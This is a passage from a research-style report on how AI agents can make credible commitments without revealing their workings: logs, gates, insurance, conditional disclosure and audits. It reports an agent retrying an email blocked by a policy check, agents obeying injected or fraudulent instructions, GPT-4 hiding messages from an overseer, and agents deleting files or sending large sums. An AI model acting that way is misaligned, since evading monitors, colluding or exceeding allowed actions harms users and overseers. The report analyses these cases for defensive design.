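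Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues changed either part of this design. This happened when the agents trained only against another learning agent, and also when they were given the exact probabilities of each simple program and a label for each learning agent. With that information, the agents didn't need to infer from behaviour whom they faced, so they didn't develop the ability to adapt.

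Adaptation matters because it gives a counterpart something to influence. Weis and colleagues demonstrated this in stages:

1. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its opponent during a game and play the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, which means pushing its opponent to cooperate while taking the larger share of the reward.
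3. They then paired two extortionate agents. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then through changes to their weights, until both cooperated.

This result is encouraging for language-model agents, which also adapt to what they read in a conversation. But the experiment used small models in a single game, and the cooperating agents had trained together. An adaptive agent that meets an extortionate stranger gets the smaller share, as in the second stage.

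### Records of what an agent did elsewhere

An agent often has too few observations of its own to judge a counterpart, especially before their first deal. The counterpart's owner could offer a log of its past actions, which can also make later cheating easier to detect. If the log raises the chance of catching each defection from 0.25 to 0.5, the lowest discount factor that supports cooperation falls from two thirds to one half.

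The log has to be hard to falsify. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish four levels of protection:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- At level 2, each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.
- At level 3, digital signatures also let outsiders check the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

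An owner who controls the whole log could still rewrite an old entry and recompute all the later hashes. The counterpart can prevent this by keeping a copy of the latest hash after each deal. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before the agent carries it out, and writing a tamper-evident record, adds a median of just 8.3 milliseconds. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records in this way.

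A genuine log can still mislead by omission. In one example from Nian and colleagues, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email, and the log shows both actions. It doesn't show that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, or that the agent changed the text and tried again. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on whether an agent followed a rule: it complied, it violated the rule, or the record cannot settle the question. If the log never records a necessary detail, such as whether someone gave approval, a longer log won't settle the question either. A log also doesn't cover anything the owner does by another route, such as running a second agent that keeps no records.

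### Reputation and new identities

If agents share what they know about each other, an agent that defects once can lose everyone's cooperation, not just its victim's. Reputation can therefore support cooperation between agents that expect to meet only once. It fails if an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

Suppose every counterpart trusts newcomers, and a new identity costs c. An agent can defect in every round and buy a new identity whenever it is caught. Each defection gains it 1, but with probability d it is caught and must spend c in the next round. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if δdc ≥ 1, so c must be at least 1/(δd). If δ = 0.9, that is 1.1 when detection is certain and 4.4 when d is 0.25. If new identities are free, defecting is better at any discount factor.

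Counterparts can create such a penalty themselves by refusing to cooperate with newcomers at first. If cheating is always detected, a cheat gets 3 in one round and 0 in the next, while an established cooperator gets 2 in both. One round of probation is enough to deter cheating if 3 ≤ 2 + 2δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. However, honest newcomers must also go through probation, so each loses a round of cooperation worth 2.

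Software makes this problem worse because an owner can easily copy or rename an agent. Any edit to a program changes its hash, so a reputation attached to the hash is lost, whereas an owner can replace the whole program and keep a reputation attached to a brand name. Reputation is better attached to the owner, who decides which agent to run and loses future business if it behaves badly, provided that owners cannot easily escape a bad reputation by creating new companies.

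### When the threat of losing future business is too weak

Watching behaviour cannot replace seeing the policy in a one-off deal between agents with no shared reputation. Even when detection is certain, deterrence requires a discount factor of at least one third, so it fails if the chance of another deal is lower than that.

Delayed detection also weakens the threat. If a supplier's faulty parts fail only ten rounds after delivery, the supplier can cheat ten times before the buyer responds. Cheating is then unprofitable only if δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/3, so the lowest discount factor that deters it rises from 0.33 to about 0.90.

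An agent also has more reason to defect when a deal is unusually large. With δ = 0.9 and certain detection, cooperation in all later rounds is worth 18. If one deal is s times the usual size, cooperating yields 2s + 18 and defecting yields 3s, so the agent gains by defecting once s is above 18. The agents can avoid this by splitting a large deal into instalments, each too small to be worth cheating on. That works for deliveries and payments, but not for a single act that can't be split, such as giving an agent the password to an account.

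An agent that cooperates only while it benefits has the same record as an honest one until a deal is large enough to tempt it, so a long record of small deals cannot distinguish the two. Before such a large deal, an agent needs either evidence about its counterpart's policy or a penalty for defection beyond lost business, such as a forfeited deposit.

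## Can agents make binding promises without revealing how they decide?

An agent can rely on a counterpart's promise without inspecting its model if something else makes the counterpart keep that promise. A program outside the model can block any action that would break the agreement, or the counterpart's owner can put up money that they lose if the counterpart breaks a promise. Both methods require checking only what the counterpart does, so its model, prompt and reasoning can stay private.

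### Letting something simpler decide

An owner can have a short program make the final decision instead of the model and let the counterpart read that program, as in a program game. But the counterpart still learns the program's decision rule. A seller who reads that a buyer's program accepts any price up to 500 dollars will ask for 500.

A mediator avoids this. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as an extra participant that acts for every agent that commits to it, while the others act for themselves. An agent can't pretend to commit and then act independently. In the disk-space game, a mediator could follow this rule:

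*If both players opt in, cooperate for both. If only one opts in, defect for that player.*

The mediator defects for a player who opts in if the other player stays out. So if player 2 opts in, player 1 gets 2 by opting in too and at most 0 by staying out. Both players opting in is therefore an equilibrium. Under this rule, opting in is also never worse than defecting. Each player reveals only that it has opted in.

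Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that symmetric games, where all players face the same choices and payoffs, always have a mediated equilibrium that maximises the players' total payoff. Such equilibria are hard to find when there are many agents, because the mediator needs a plan for every group that might opt in, and twenty agents can form more than a million groups.

The players must trust the mediator and give it control of their disks. When the stakes are money, a smart contract can do a similar job. A smart contract is a program that can hold deposits and pay them out by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can alter it.

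Suppose each player deposits 1.5, the contract takes effect only when both have paid, and a player who defects forfeits the deposit. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the other defects, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −1.5, ignoring any share of the other's forfeited deposit. Cooperating is now better in both cases. Any deposit above 1 works if the contract always detects who defected. But a program on a blockchain can't detect whether a disk is open, so it relies on someone to report this.

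### A gate that demands proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to bind an agent to an agreement while it still makes its own decisions. The agent runs inside a gate called the Airlock, which holds the money, documents and passwords that the agreement covers. The agent can use them only by sending the Airlock a request and a mathematical proof that the request complies with the agreement.

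In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

- Travel spending, including fees, is at most 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to recipients on an approved list, which contains just the consulate.
- Every hotel booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

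The contract also has a goal of confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow until the agent proves that it has reached the goal. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back. No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews.

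Each request goes through the following steps:

1. The Airlock shows the agent the current state of the task but hides private details such as the passport's contents.
2. The agent chooses an action and writes a proof, or has another program write it.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier statement.
4. A small proof checker verifies the proof.
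5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

The statement in step 3 has to allow for what the agent doesn't know. Let C(s) mean that the state s satisfies every clause. The agent must prove that, for every state s that fits what it has seen and for which C(s) holds, the action is possible and C(s′) holds for every state s′ that could occur during the action. The agent must also allow for changes that happen while the Airlock is checking the proof.

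The Airlock records the maximum cost of each payment before sending it, so the record already covers charges that arrive late. To show that a new payment stays within the budget, the agent must prove that *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000, where *b* is the recorded total and *q* is the most the new payment could cost. The agent could therefore book one night for 900 euros and two for 500. A simpler gate that capped every night at 600 euros would also protect the budget, but it would reject the 900-euro room.

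Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an invented session. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent then has the hotel rated, but it scores only 5, and asking again returns the same recorded score. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to an address that isn't on the list, and the Airlock refuses that too. Neither refusal requires the Airlock to recognise the conflict of interest or the fraud.

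The agent also claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the claim. Once the agent can prove that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family. The contract protects the agency too, since the family can't withhold the fee after the work is done.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers every agent, including a malicious one, and every sequence of requests. It states that the agreed protections hold from the start of the contract until it closes. The Airlock pays the fee only if the agent has reached the goal, and it starts either payment or termination by the deadline. The theorem has seven assumptions:

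1. The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
2. The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen while the tools run.
3. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and maintains them between the agent's actions.
4. The Airlock runs as specified.
5. The Airlock's records describe the world correctly.
6. If the records are correct, the clauses are enough to protect what the parties wanted to protect.
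7. The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. Most of the difficulty is in assumptions 2, 5 and 6, which concern hotels, payment companies and the parties' own intentions.

The paper by Ciliberto and colleagues provides definitions and proofs checked in Lean, but no experiments. Nobody has yet measured how often agents can find the proofs they need in time, or how much overhead the arrangement adds. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that tests count completed tasks as well as violations, because otherwise a gate that rejected every request would get a perfect score.

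### Paying for broken promises

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent act freely and compensates the user afterwards if the agent breaks a promise. The company that provides the agent publishes the promises as code, such as "the agent emails only people on this list", and backs each one with a reserve held in a smart contract. In one example, the payout is 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and the reserve is 1 ETH, enough for ten claims.

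1. Software connected to the agent's tools logs every tool call and every permission decision. After each entry it signs a hash of the log and sends it to the user. It also signs each call before the call runs, so that the provider can't leave the call out of the log.
2. A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and posts a bond, a deposit that discourages unfounded claims.
3. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier.
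4. The verifier compares the log with the signed hashes and runs the promise's code on it.
5. If the agent broke the promise, or the log is missing or altered, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

In two trials on a live blockchain, the provider deleted a forbidden action from its log before committing the log to the blockchain. The user won the claim only in the trial where they had kept a signed hash. The system adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call, and committing a session's log costs less than one cent.

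Hua and colleagues measured how many violations the system catches on three sets of test tasks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. In τ³-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop, and in ClawsBench they do office work. The last two columns count sessions that the system flagged even though they contained no violation.

| Benchmark | Sessions with a violation | Caught with ordinary logs | Caught with fuller logs | False alarms, ordinary logs | False alarms, fuller logs |
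|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | not tested | 16 of 194 | not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |

Overall, the system caught 63.6 per cent of these sessions with ordinary logs. The figure rises to 79.8 per cent with fuller logs, if the AgentDojo result stays the same.

AgentDojo is the easiest case because its promises are lists of permitted recipients, which a program can compare with the recipient in the log. The τ³-bench agents must get the customer's permission before making changes, but customers give it in conversation, and a reply like "Yes, go ahead" doesn't identify the exact booking or refund they approved. Hua and colleagues therefore added a tool that asks the customer to approve a particular action and logs the answer. Checking the promises that used this record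 revealed violations in 136 sessions.

Detecting some violations still requires someone to interpret the conversation. In 81 of the sessions the system missed, the question was whether what the agent told the customer came from the customer or its tools. In another 17, it was whether the agent should have handled the request at all. Ordinary language also causes false alarms. In one task, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gives her address in the message. The system flags the email because her address isn't on the list of permitted recipients.

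The results for τ³-bench and ClawsBench also depend on labels from three language models, which decided by majority vote whether each session contained a violation. Human reviewers agreed with these labels on 27 of 30 sampled sessions from τ³-bench and 24 of 30 from ClawsBench. In the ClawsBench sample, the models found only one of the five violations that the humans found, so the figures for that benchmark are unreliable.

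More importantly, these agents weren't trying to evade the insurance. The design assumes that the provider installs the logging software correctly and that the log is accurate. That is reasonable for a provider that wants to reassure customers, but an owner who plans to cheat could tamper with the logging.

### Which of the five claims still matter?

Each arrangement spares the counterpart some of the five claims behind "I have seen your code" and leaves others open.

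| Arrangement | What the counterpart no longer has to verify | What it still has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | How the model behaves | That this program is running, that its choice takes effect and that nobody can replace it |
| Mediator | Anything about how the agent decides | The mediator's rule, and its control over the players' actions |
| Smart contract | That the disclosed contract is genuine, running and unchanged | What the contract's code does, and whether reports from outside the blockchain are true |
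| Airlock | Which model is running, how it behaves and whether its owner replaces it | The Airlock itself, and its control over everything the contract covers |
| Insurance | The same as for the Airlock, if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating | That the log is accurate and the reserve is large enough |

With an Airlock, the five claims apply to the gate instead of the agent, and the gate is much easier to check. Its software is open, and a signed hardware report can show which version is running. The agency can change its model halfway through the trip without weakening the guarantee, because the gate applies the same test to every request. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that anyone can therefore host an Airlock. That seems too optimistic, because someone with physical access to a server can defeat its hardware protections, so a neutral host would be safer than the agency.

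A gate closes the credibility gap for actions that pass through it. In Clifton's example, a robot's program outputs "cooperate" while its arm presses "defect". The travel agency's agent cannot make payments itself. Instead, the Airlock makes exactly the payment it has checked. To do the same for the robot, a gate would have to control the arm's motor, and the owner would have to have no other way to move the arm.

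Blocking actions can't stop an agent from cheating by doing nothing. In the disk-space game, for example, a player defects by leaving the disk closed. The players would have to let the gate open the disks for them, or use an escrow. The travel contract uses an escrow for this reason. An agent that never books anything doesn't get the 300 euros, though the family may still have lost a month.

### Where these promises fail

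A gate enforces the contract as written, which may differ from what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. Using a rating model makes a vague term checkable, but a hotel can write its description to get a high rating. Terms such as "negotiate in good faith" are even harder to check. Hua and colleagues exclude promises that depend on judgement, so their insurance couldn't be used to settle whether an article that an agent published about a software maintainer was defamatory.

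Actions outside the gate can undo its guarantee. If the travel agent has its own copy of the payment password, it can spend money that never appears in the Airlock's records, so the real total can exceed 2,000 euros while the recorded total stays below it. Changing the description of the tools to allow for such spending wouldn't help, because the agent could then never prove that a payment was safe. Information the agent reads can also leak. If its model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sends to the model, even though the Airlock checks every action.

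General-purpose tools leave a similar gap in the insurance. Hua and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home directory with a single mistaken command. A promise could require the user to approve the exact command, but the log wouldn't show which files the command would delete.

Both systems also depend on outside information. A digital signature can prove that a booking service sent a confirmation, but not that the hotel will keep the room. If the hotel cancels without notice, the Airlock may pay the agency for a trip that the family can't take. The parties can ask the hotel or the booking service to accept responsibility for such failures, but then they must trust that company or be able to sue it.

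Finally, a penalty may be too small for the harm. The insurance has a fixed payout for each promise, whatever the loss, and pays at most once per session for the same promise. After one breach, an agent can break that promise again in the same session without a further penalty. In one real case, a stranger asked an agent for about 320 dollars' worth of tokens, and the agent sent tokens that its operator valued at about 450,000 dollars. A payout of 0.1 ETH, a few hundred dollars, would have made little difference. Penalties also need to be larger when checks are less reliable, because some breaches will go unproven.

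The reserve may also be gone when a user needs it. A provider that knows how to make its own agent break a promise can do so in its own sessions and claim the money back before real users file claims. Anyone can see on the blockchain that the reserve is empty, so this would damage the provider's reputation, but that won't deter a provider that plans to disappear.

Money also can't undo every harm. An overcharge is easy to refund, but nobody can recall a passport scan once a thief has it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept this limit in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. Before an agent acts, their bond system sorts possible losses into those a contract could settle automatically, those that need an arbitrator, and those it excludes. Bonds therefore suit losses that money can repair, while irreversible actions call for a gate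 that can stop them before they happen.

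## What does an agent risk by being readable, and can it reveal only part?

Gates and bonds cover only promises that a program can check. To back any other promise, an agent has to show its counterpart something about itself, and the counterpart may use what it learns for other purposes. So even the owner of an honest agent can have good reasons to refuse an inspection.

### What a counterpart can do with what it reads

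The simplest risk for a readable agent is getting a worse price, since a seller who can read the highest price a buyer would accept will charge exactly that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls information a strategic asset that self-interested agents naturally protect.

Secrecy can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a product costs a seller 300 dollars to supply, and the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 500 or 350. Asking 500 earns the seller 200 half the time, or 100 on average, while asking 350 always earns 50. The seller therefore asks 500, and half the time there is no sale, even though any price between 300 and 350 would have benefited both. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from the agents' incentives, so more capable agents won't necessarily avoid them.

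Disclosure can also expose weaknesses. A counterpart that has an agent's weights can test messages on its own copy until one makes the copy accept a bad deal, and the owner never sees the attempts. In RevengeBench, language models won more often when they had their opponent's true source code. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models that share vulnerabilities, so the damage may spread to other owners. If the weights are already public, disclosing them does the owner no further harm, but the prompt and memory still need protecting.

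### Threats and collusion

Being able to make more credible commitments can help an agent coerce others. In an example from Clifton, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A threatener that isn't bound to its threat has no reason to carry it out after a refusal, so the target can ignore it. But if the threatener can show the target a program that will carry out the threat automatically, the target does better by giving in. Clifton warns that research on credible commitment could therefore make threats more effective and more common.

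A target can defend itself against threats by showing that it never gives in. Each side then wants to commit first, and if both commit at the same time, the threatener carries out the threat. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive at each other and one can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. Transparency can make this race worse, because a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel if the other can see it. It can also help, because a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished.

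Agents that can read each other may also cooperate at everyone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues report that when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. The algorithms used data such as past prices and information about competitors. If they could have read each other's pricing rules, they could have punished a price cut before it happened.

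Monitoring the agents' messages may not prevent this. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Two agents that disclose their workings only to each other would have such knowledge.

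### When one side understands more

Two agents can exchange the same amount of information and still learn very different amounts. If they show each other their code and prompts, the stronger model may find every weakness in the weaker one's, while the weaker model may miss a trap. Hammond and colleagues note that differences in model size and training data can make it easier for one model to deceive another.

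Unequal ability to check can prevent cooperation in the disk-space game, where a check with no false alarms must catch at least a third of cheats for cooperation to hold. Suppose the stronger agent's check catches 90 per cent and the weaker agent's catches 20 per cent. The stronger agent's owner can then earn 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 on average by submitting a program that always defects, compared with 2 for cooperating. If the weaker side realises this, it defects too, and both get 0.

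The stronger side therefore also benefits from being easier to understand. It could pay for an auditor that the weaker side trusts, or let a short program or a gate make the final decision. It could also supply a proof, which takes far less skill to check than to find. But none of these stops the stronger side from exploiting what it reads about the weaker one, so the weaker side should disclose less or attach conditions.

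### Disclosing on condition

An agent could reveal its private information only to counterparts that have committed not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study this idea in a game where each player has a type, meaning its private information, such as its costs or strength. Each player submits a commitment device, which can read the other players' devices and makes two decisions: whom to tell the player's type, and what action to take. The device that supports cooperation follows this rule:

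*If everyone else has submitted the agreed device, disclose my type to them and take the agreed action. Otherwise, disclose nothing to anyone who hasn't submitted it, and punish them.*

An earlier version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) works through an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split. If country 2 refuses, they fight, and the winner takes everything. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 doesn't. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspection that shows its army's strength would also reveal where the weak point is.

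Suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is strong. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Attacking the weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.05 and lowers country 2's by 0.15, while attacking the wrong place lowers country 1's by 0.1.

1. A weak country 2 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it accepts an offer of 0.2. A strong one expects 0.5 and refuses anything less.
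2. If country 1 offers 0.2, it gets 0.8 when country 2 is weak and 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3 when it is strong, an average of 0.6. If it offers 0.5, both types accept and it gets 0.5. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 goes to war.
3. If a strong country 2 allows an inspection, country 1 offers it 0.5 but also attacks the weak point. Country 2 ends up with 0.35, which is less than it expects from war, so it refuses the inspection.
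4. Suppose country 1 instead commits to offering 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one, and never to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 can then safely disclose its type.

The table shows the payoffs when country 2 is strong.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, so war | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure without conditions | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Disclosure on condition | 0.4 | 0.6 |

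This commitment also raises country 1's average from 0.6 to 0.64, since country 1 still gets 0.8 from a weak country 2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it together and every player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. Forges's earlier theorem, for players who can commit but can't verifiably disclose their types, also requires that nobody could gain by lying about their type. The agreement in the example fails this requirement because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong, a problem that verified disclosure removes.

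The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The devices must be binding and able to read one another, and a player must be unable to disclose a false type. The players must also agree on how likely each type is and share a source of random numbers they all trust, though they don't need a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and commitment ability the theorem requires.

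Like the copy-matcher, the device in the theorem recognises only exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt the grounded FairBot. Their program simulates its counterparts and discloses its type if they would disclose and cooperate too. With a small probability ε, it discloses without checking. A player who switches to another program can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. For ε = 0.01, that is about 2 per cent of *u*. The program may occasionally reveal its type to a player who cheats, even while punishing that player.

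If an agent shares its program, a counterpart may also be able to read the agent's private information directly from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module. Alternatively, the agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. It may not be possible to separate a neural network's strategy from its private information, and independently trained agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments at all.

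Conditional disclosure can also harm outsiders. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction in which two firms pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each bids half the square of that value. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a profit of 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms could agree that the one with the lower value bids nothing and the other bids a token amount. The expected profit of the firm that values the prize at 0.8 then nearly doubles, to just under 0.64, while the auctioneer's average income falls from a third to almost nothing.

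### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Sometimes a counterpart needs to know only one fact, such as whether a buyer can afford the price. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing the buyer's budget. Suppose a buyer has 800 dollars in the bank and the price is 500. One standard method works as follows:

1. The bank signs a commitment to the balance, which fixes the number without showing it.
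2. The seller subtracts the price from the commitment. Some commitments allow this kind of arithmetic, so the seller now has a commitment to the difference, 300, without being able to read it.
3. The buyer writes 300 in binary, as 256 + 32 + 8 + 4, and commits to each of ten binary digits separately.
4. The buyer proves in zero knowledge that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed difference.

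Ten binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the difference can't be negative. The seller learns that the buyer has at least 500 dollars and, from the number of digits, at most 1,523. Without the bank's signature, the proof would be worthless, because the buyer could commit to any number.

Repeated proofs can still give the secret away. If the buyer proves that it has at least 500, then at least 750, but refuses to prove 900, the seller can guess that the balance is between 750 and 899. About ten well-chosen questions are enough to find the exact balance. A careful buyer would therefore agree on a price first, then give only one proof, that it has enough to pay.

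A similar idea works for physical objects. Clifton cites a 2014 paper by Glaser and colleagues on checking nuclear warheads due for dismantling. Inspectors want to know that a warhead is real, but its owner can't let them learn its design. The owner shines neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors, and the number that reaches each detector depends on the design. Before the test, the owner secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a real warhead would add 300 to one detector and 500 to another, the starting counts are 700 and 500, and both finish at about 1,000. The inspectors then see only equal totals, which reveal nothing about the design. A fake that lets through a different pattern of neutrons produces uneven totals.

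The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which to use on the object being tested and which on a warhead they already trust. If the owner has prepared one set for a fake, the inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of using it on the trusted warhead and discovering the fraud. After five independent rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection is about 3 per cent.

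The warhead test shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors need a genuine warhead for comparison. In principle, a similar test could compare a robot's wiring with an approved robot's, which would help with Clifton's credibility gap. But a zero-knowledge proof can't establish a claim that nobody knows how to prove, such as that an agent will negotiate in good faith.

### A neutral room

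Some facts are too complicated to reduce to one property. An investor can't judge an invention without seeing it, but an inventor who shows it may never get paid. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, which works like a sealed negotiating room:

1. The inventor gives its agent the invention, and the investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
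2. Inside the room, the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain over the price.
3. Each agent accepts the deal or exits.
4. If both accept, the room releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor can copy whatever it sees, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40. In the room, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) points out that once theft is impossible, the inventor does best by telling its agent to disclose everything. This holds only if the hardware and the room's program are secure.

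Because hardware isn't perfectly secure, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them must collude to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* the penalty. The derivation in the paper contains an inconsistent step, but its final formula makes a secret safe if its value is at most

*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

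With a penalty of 10 million dollars and a 20 per cent chance of detection, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 2.5 million dollars, and three can protect one worth up to about 28.6 million. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the limit for three providers falls to about 1.9 million. The lower chance may be more realistic, because a physical attack on a server might leave no trace. If an invention is worth more than the limit, Stephenson and colleagues recommend disclosing only part of it.

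The agents inside can also make mistakes or talk each other into bad deals. Stephenson and colleagues find that a cap on the investor's budget and the inventor's right to reject a low price preserve most of the gains. Leaks through the result are harder to prevent. If the room outputs a price with a million possible values, the investor's agent could hide about 20 bits in the price's digits. That is too little for a whole design but enough for a password or a key measurement. The room should therefore release as little as possible, and nothing beyond "no deal" when the negotiation fails.

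*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, suggests using a capable model as the trusted third party. Both sides would give it their private data, and the system would limit its inputs and outputs, control where information flows, and keep no memory afterwards. The proposal is meant for problems too large for the cryptographic methods that let parties compute a result together without seeing each other's data. However, both sides must trust the model's judgement. A hidden bias in the model, or a manipulative message from one side, could decide the outcome without leaking any data.

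### What a refusal reveals

When disclosure is easy, staying silent also reveals information, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose sellers offer agents worth 100, 50 or 30 to a buyer, in equal numbers, and the buyer pays whatever it expects an agent to be worth. If nobody discloses, the buyer pays the average, 60. Sellers with agents worth 100 can get more by proving their agents' value, so they do. The average of the rest is then 40, so sellers with agents worth 50 do the same. The buyer can then infer that any seller who still refuses has an agent worth 30.

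By the same reasoning, an agent that refuses a free and harmless check of its honesty probably has something to hide. But this reasoning fails in several common situations.

Disclosure may be expensive. If proving an agent's value costs 30, only sellers with agents worth 100 do it. Sellers with agents worth 50 stay silent because they would keep only 20 after paying for the proof, and a buyer pays 40 for an unproven agent.

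The buyer may also not know whether a seller can disclose. Suppose half the sellers of each kind can't prove anything, perhaps because their agents run on another company's model. Sellers whose agents are worth 100 disclose if they can. The remaining sellers' agents are worth 52 on average, so sellers who could prove that their agents are worth 50 prefer to stay silent.

In other cases, as in the war example, an agent can't prove a favorable fact about itself without also revealing something harmful. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would do so whenever it was strong, so staying silent would reveal that it was weak. Proofs that reveal only part of an agent's information therefore make honest disclosure safer, but they also make it harder to keep a secret without arousing suspicion.

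Finally, an agent may not want its counterpart to know its type, whatever that type is. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the better-informed side would lose by revealing everything, because the other side would then set terms that leave the informed side no better off than with no deal. For example, a buyer that refuses to reveal its price limit may still be honest. The paper also finds that, in some equilibria, being able to disclose leaves the informed side worse off than having no evidence to offer.

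## How can partial checks be combined into an audit scheme?

Agents that keep some of their workings private can still offer each other partial evidence, such as a hardware report, a test result or a deposit. None of these is enough on its own for a large deal. An audit scheme combines them by specifying which checks the agents use, how often they use them and the penalty for failing one.

### How often to audit

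The inspection game models this choice. One player decides whether to cheat and the other whether to inspect. Suppose an owner gains 100 by making its agent cheat. An audit detects cheating half the time, and the owner then pays a penalty of 1,000 but keeps the gain. If the auditor checks a randomly chosen fraction *a* of deals, the expected penalty for cheating is *a* × 0.5 × 1,000 = 500*a*. Cheating isn't profitable if this is at least 100, so an audit rate of 0.2 is enough to deter it.

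The expected penalty for cheating is the audit rate times the detection rate times the size of the penalty, so a scheme can make up for a weak check with more frequent audits or a larger penalty. Very rare audits with an enormous penalty would be cheapest in theory, but an owner can't lose more than it has, and honest owners will sometimes be penalized by mistake.

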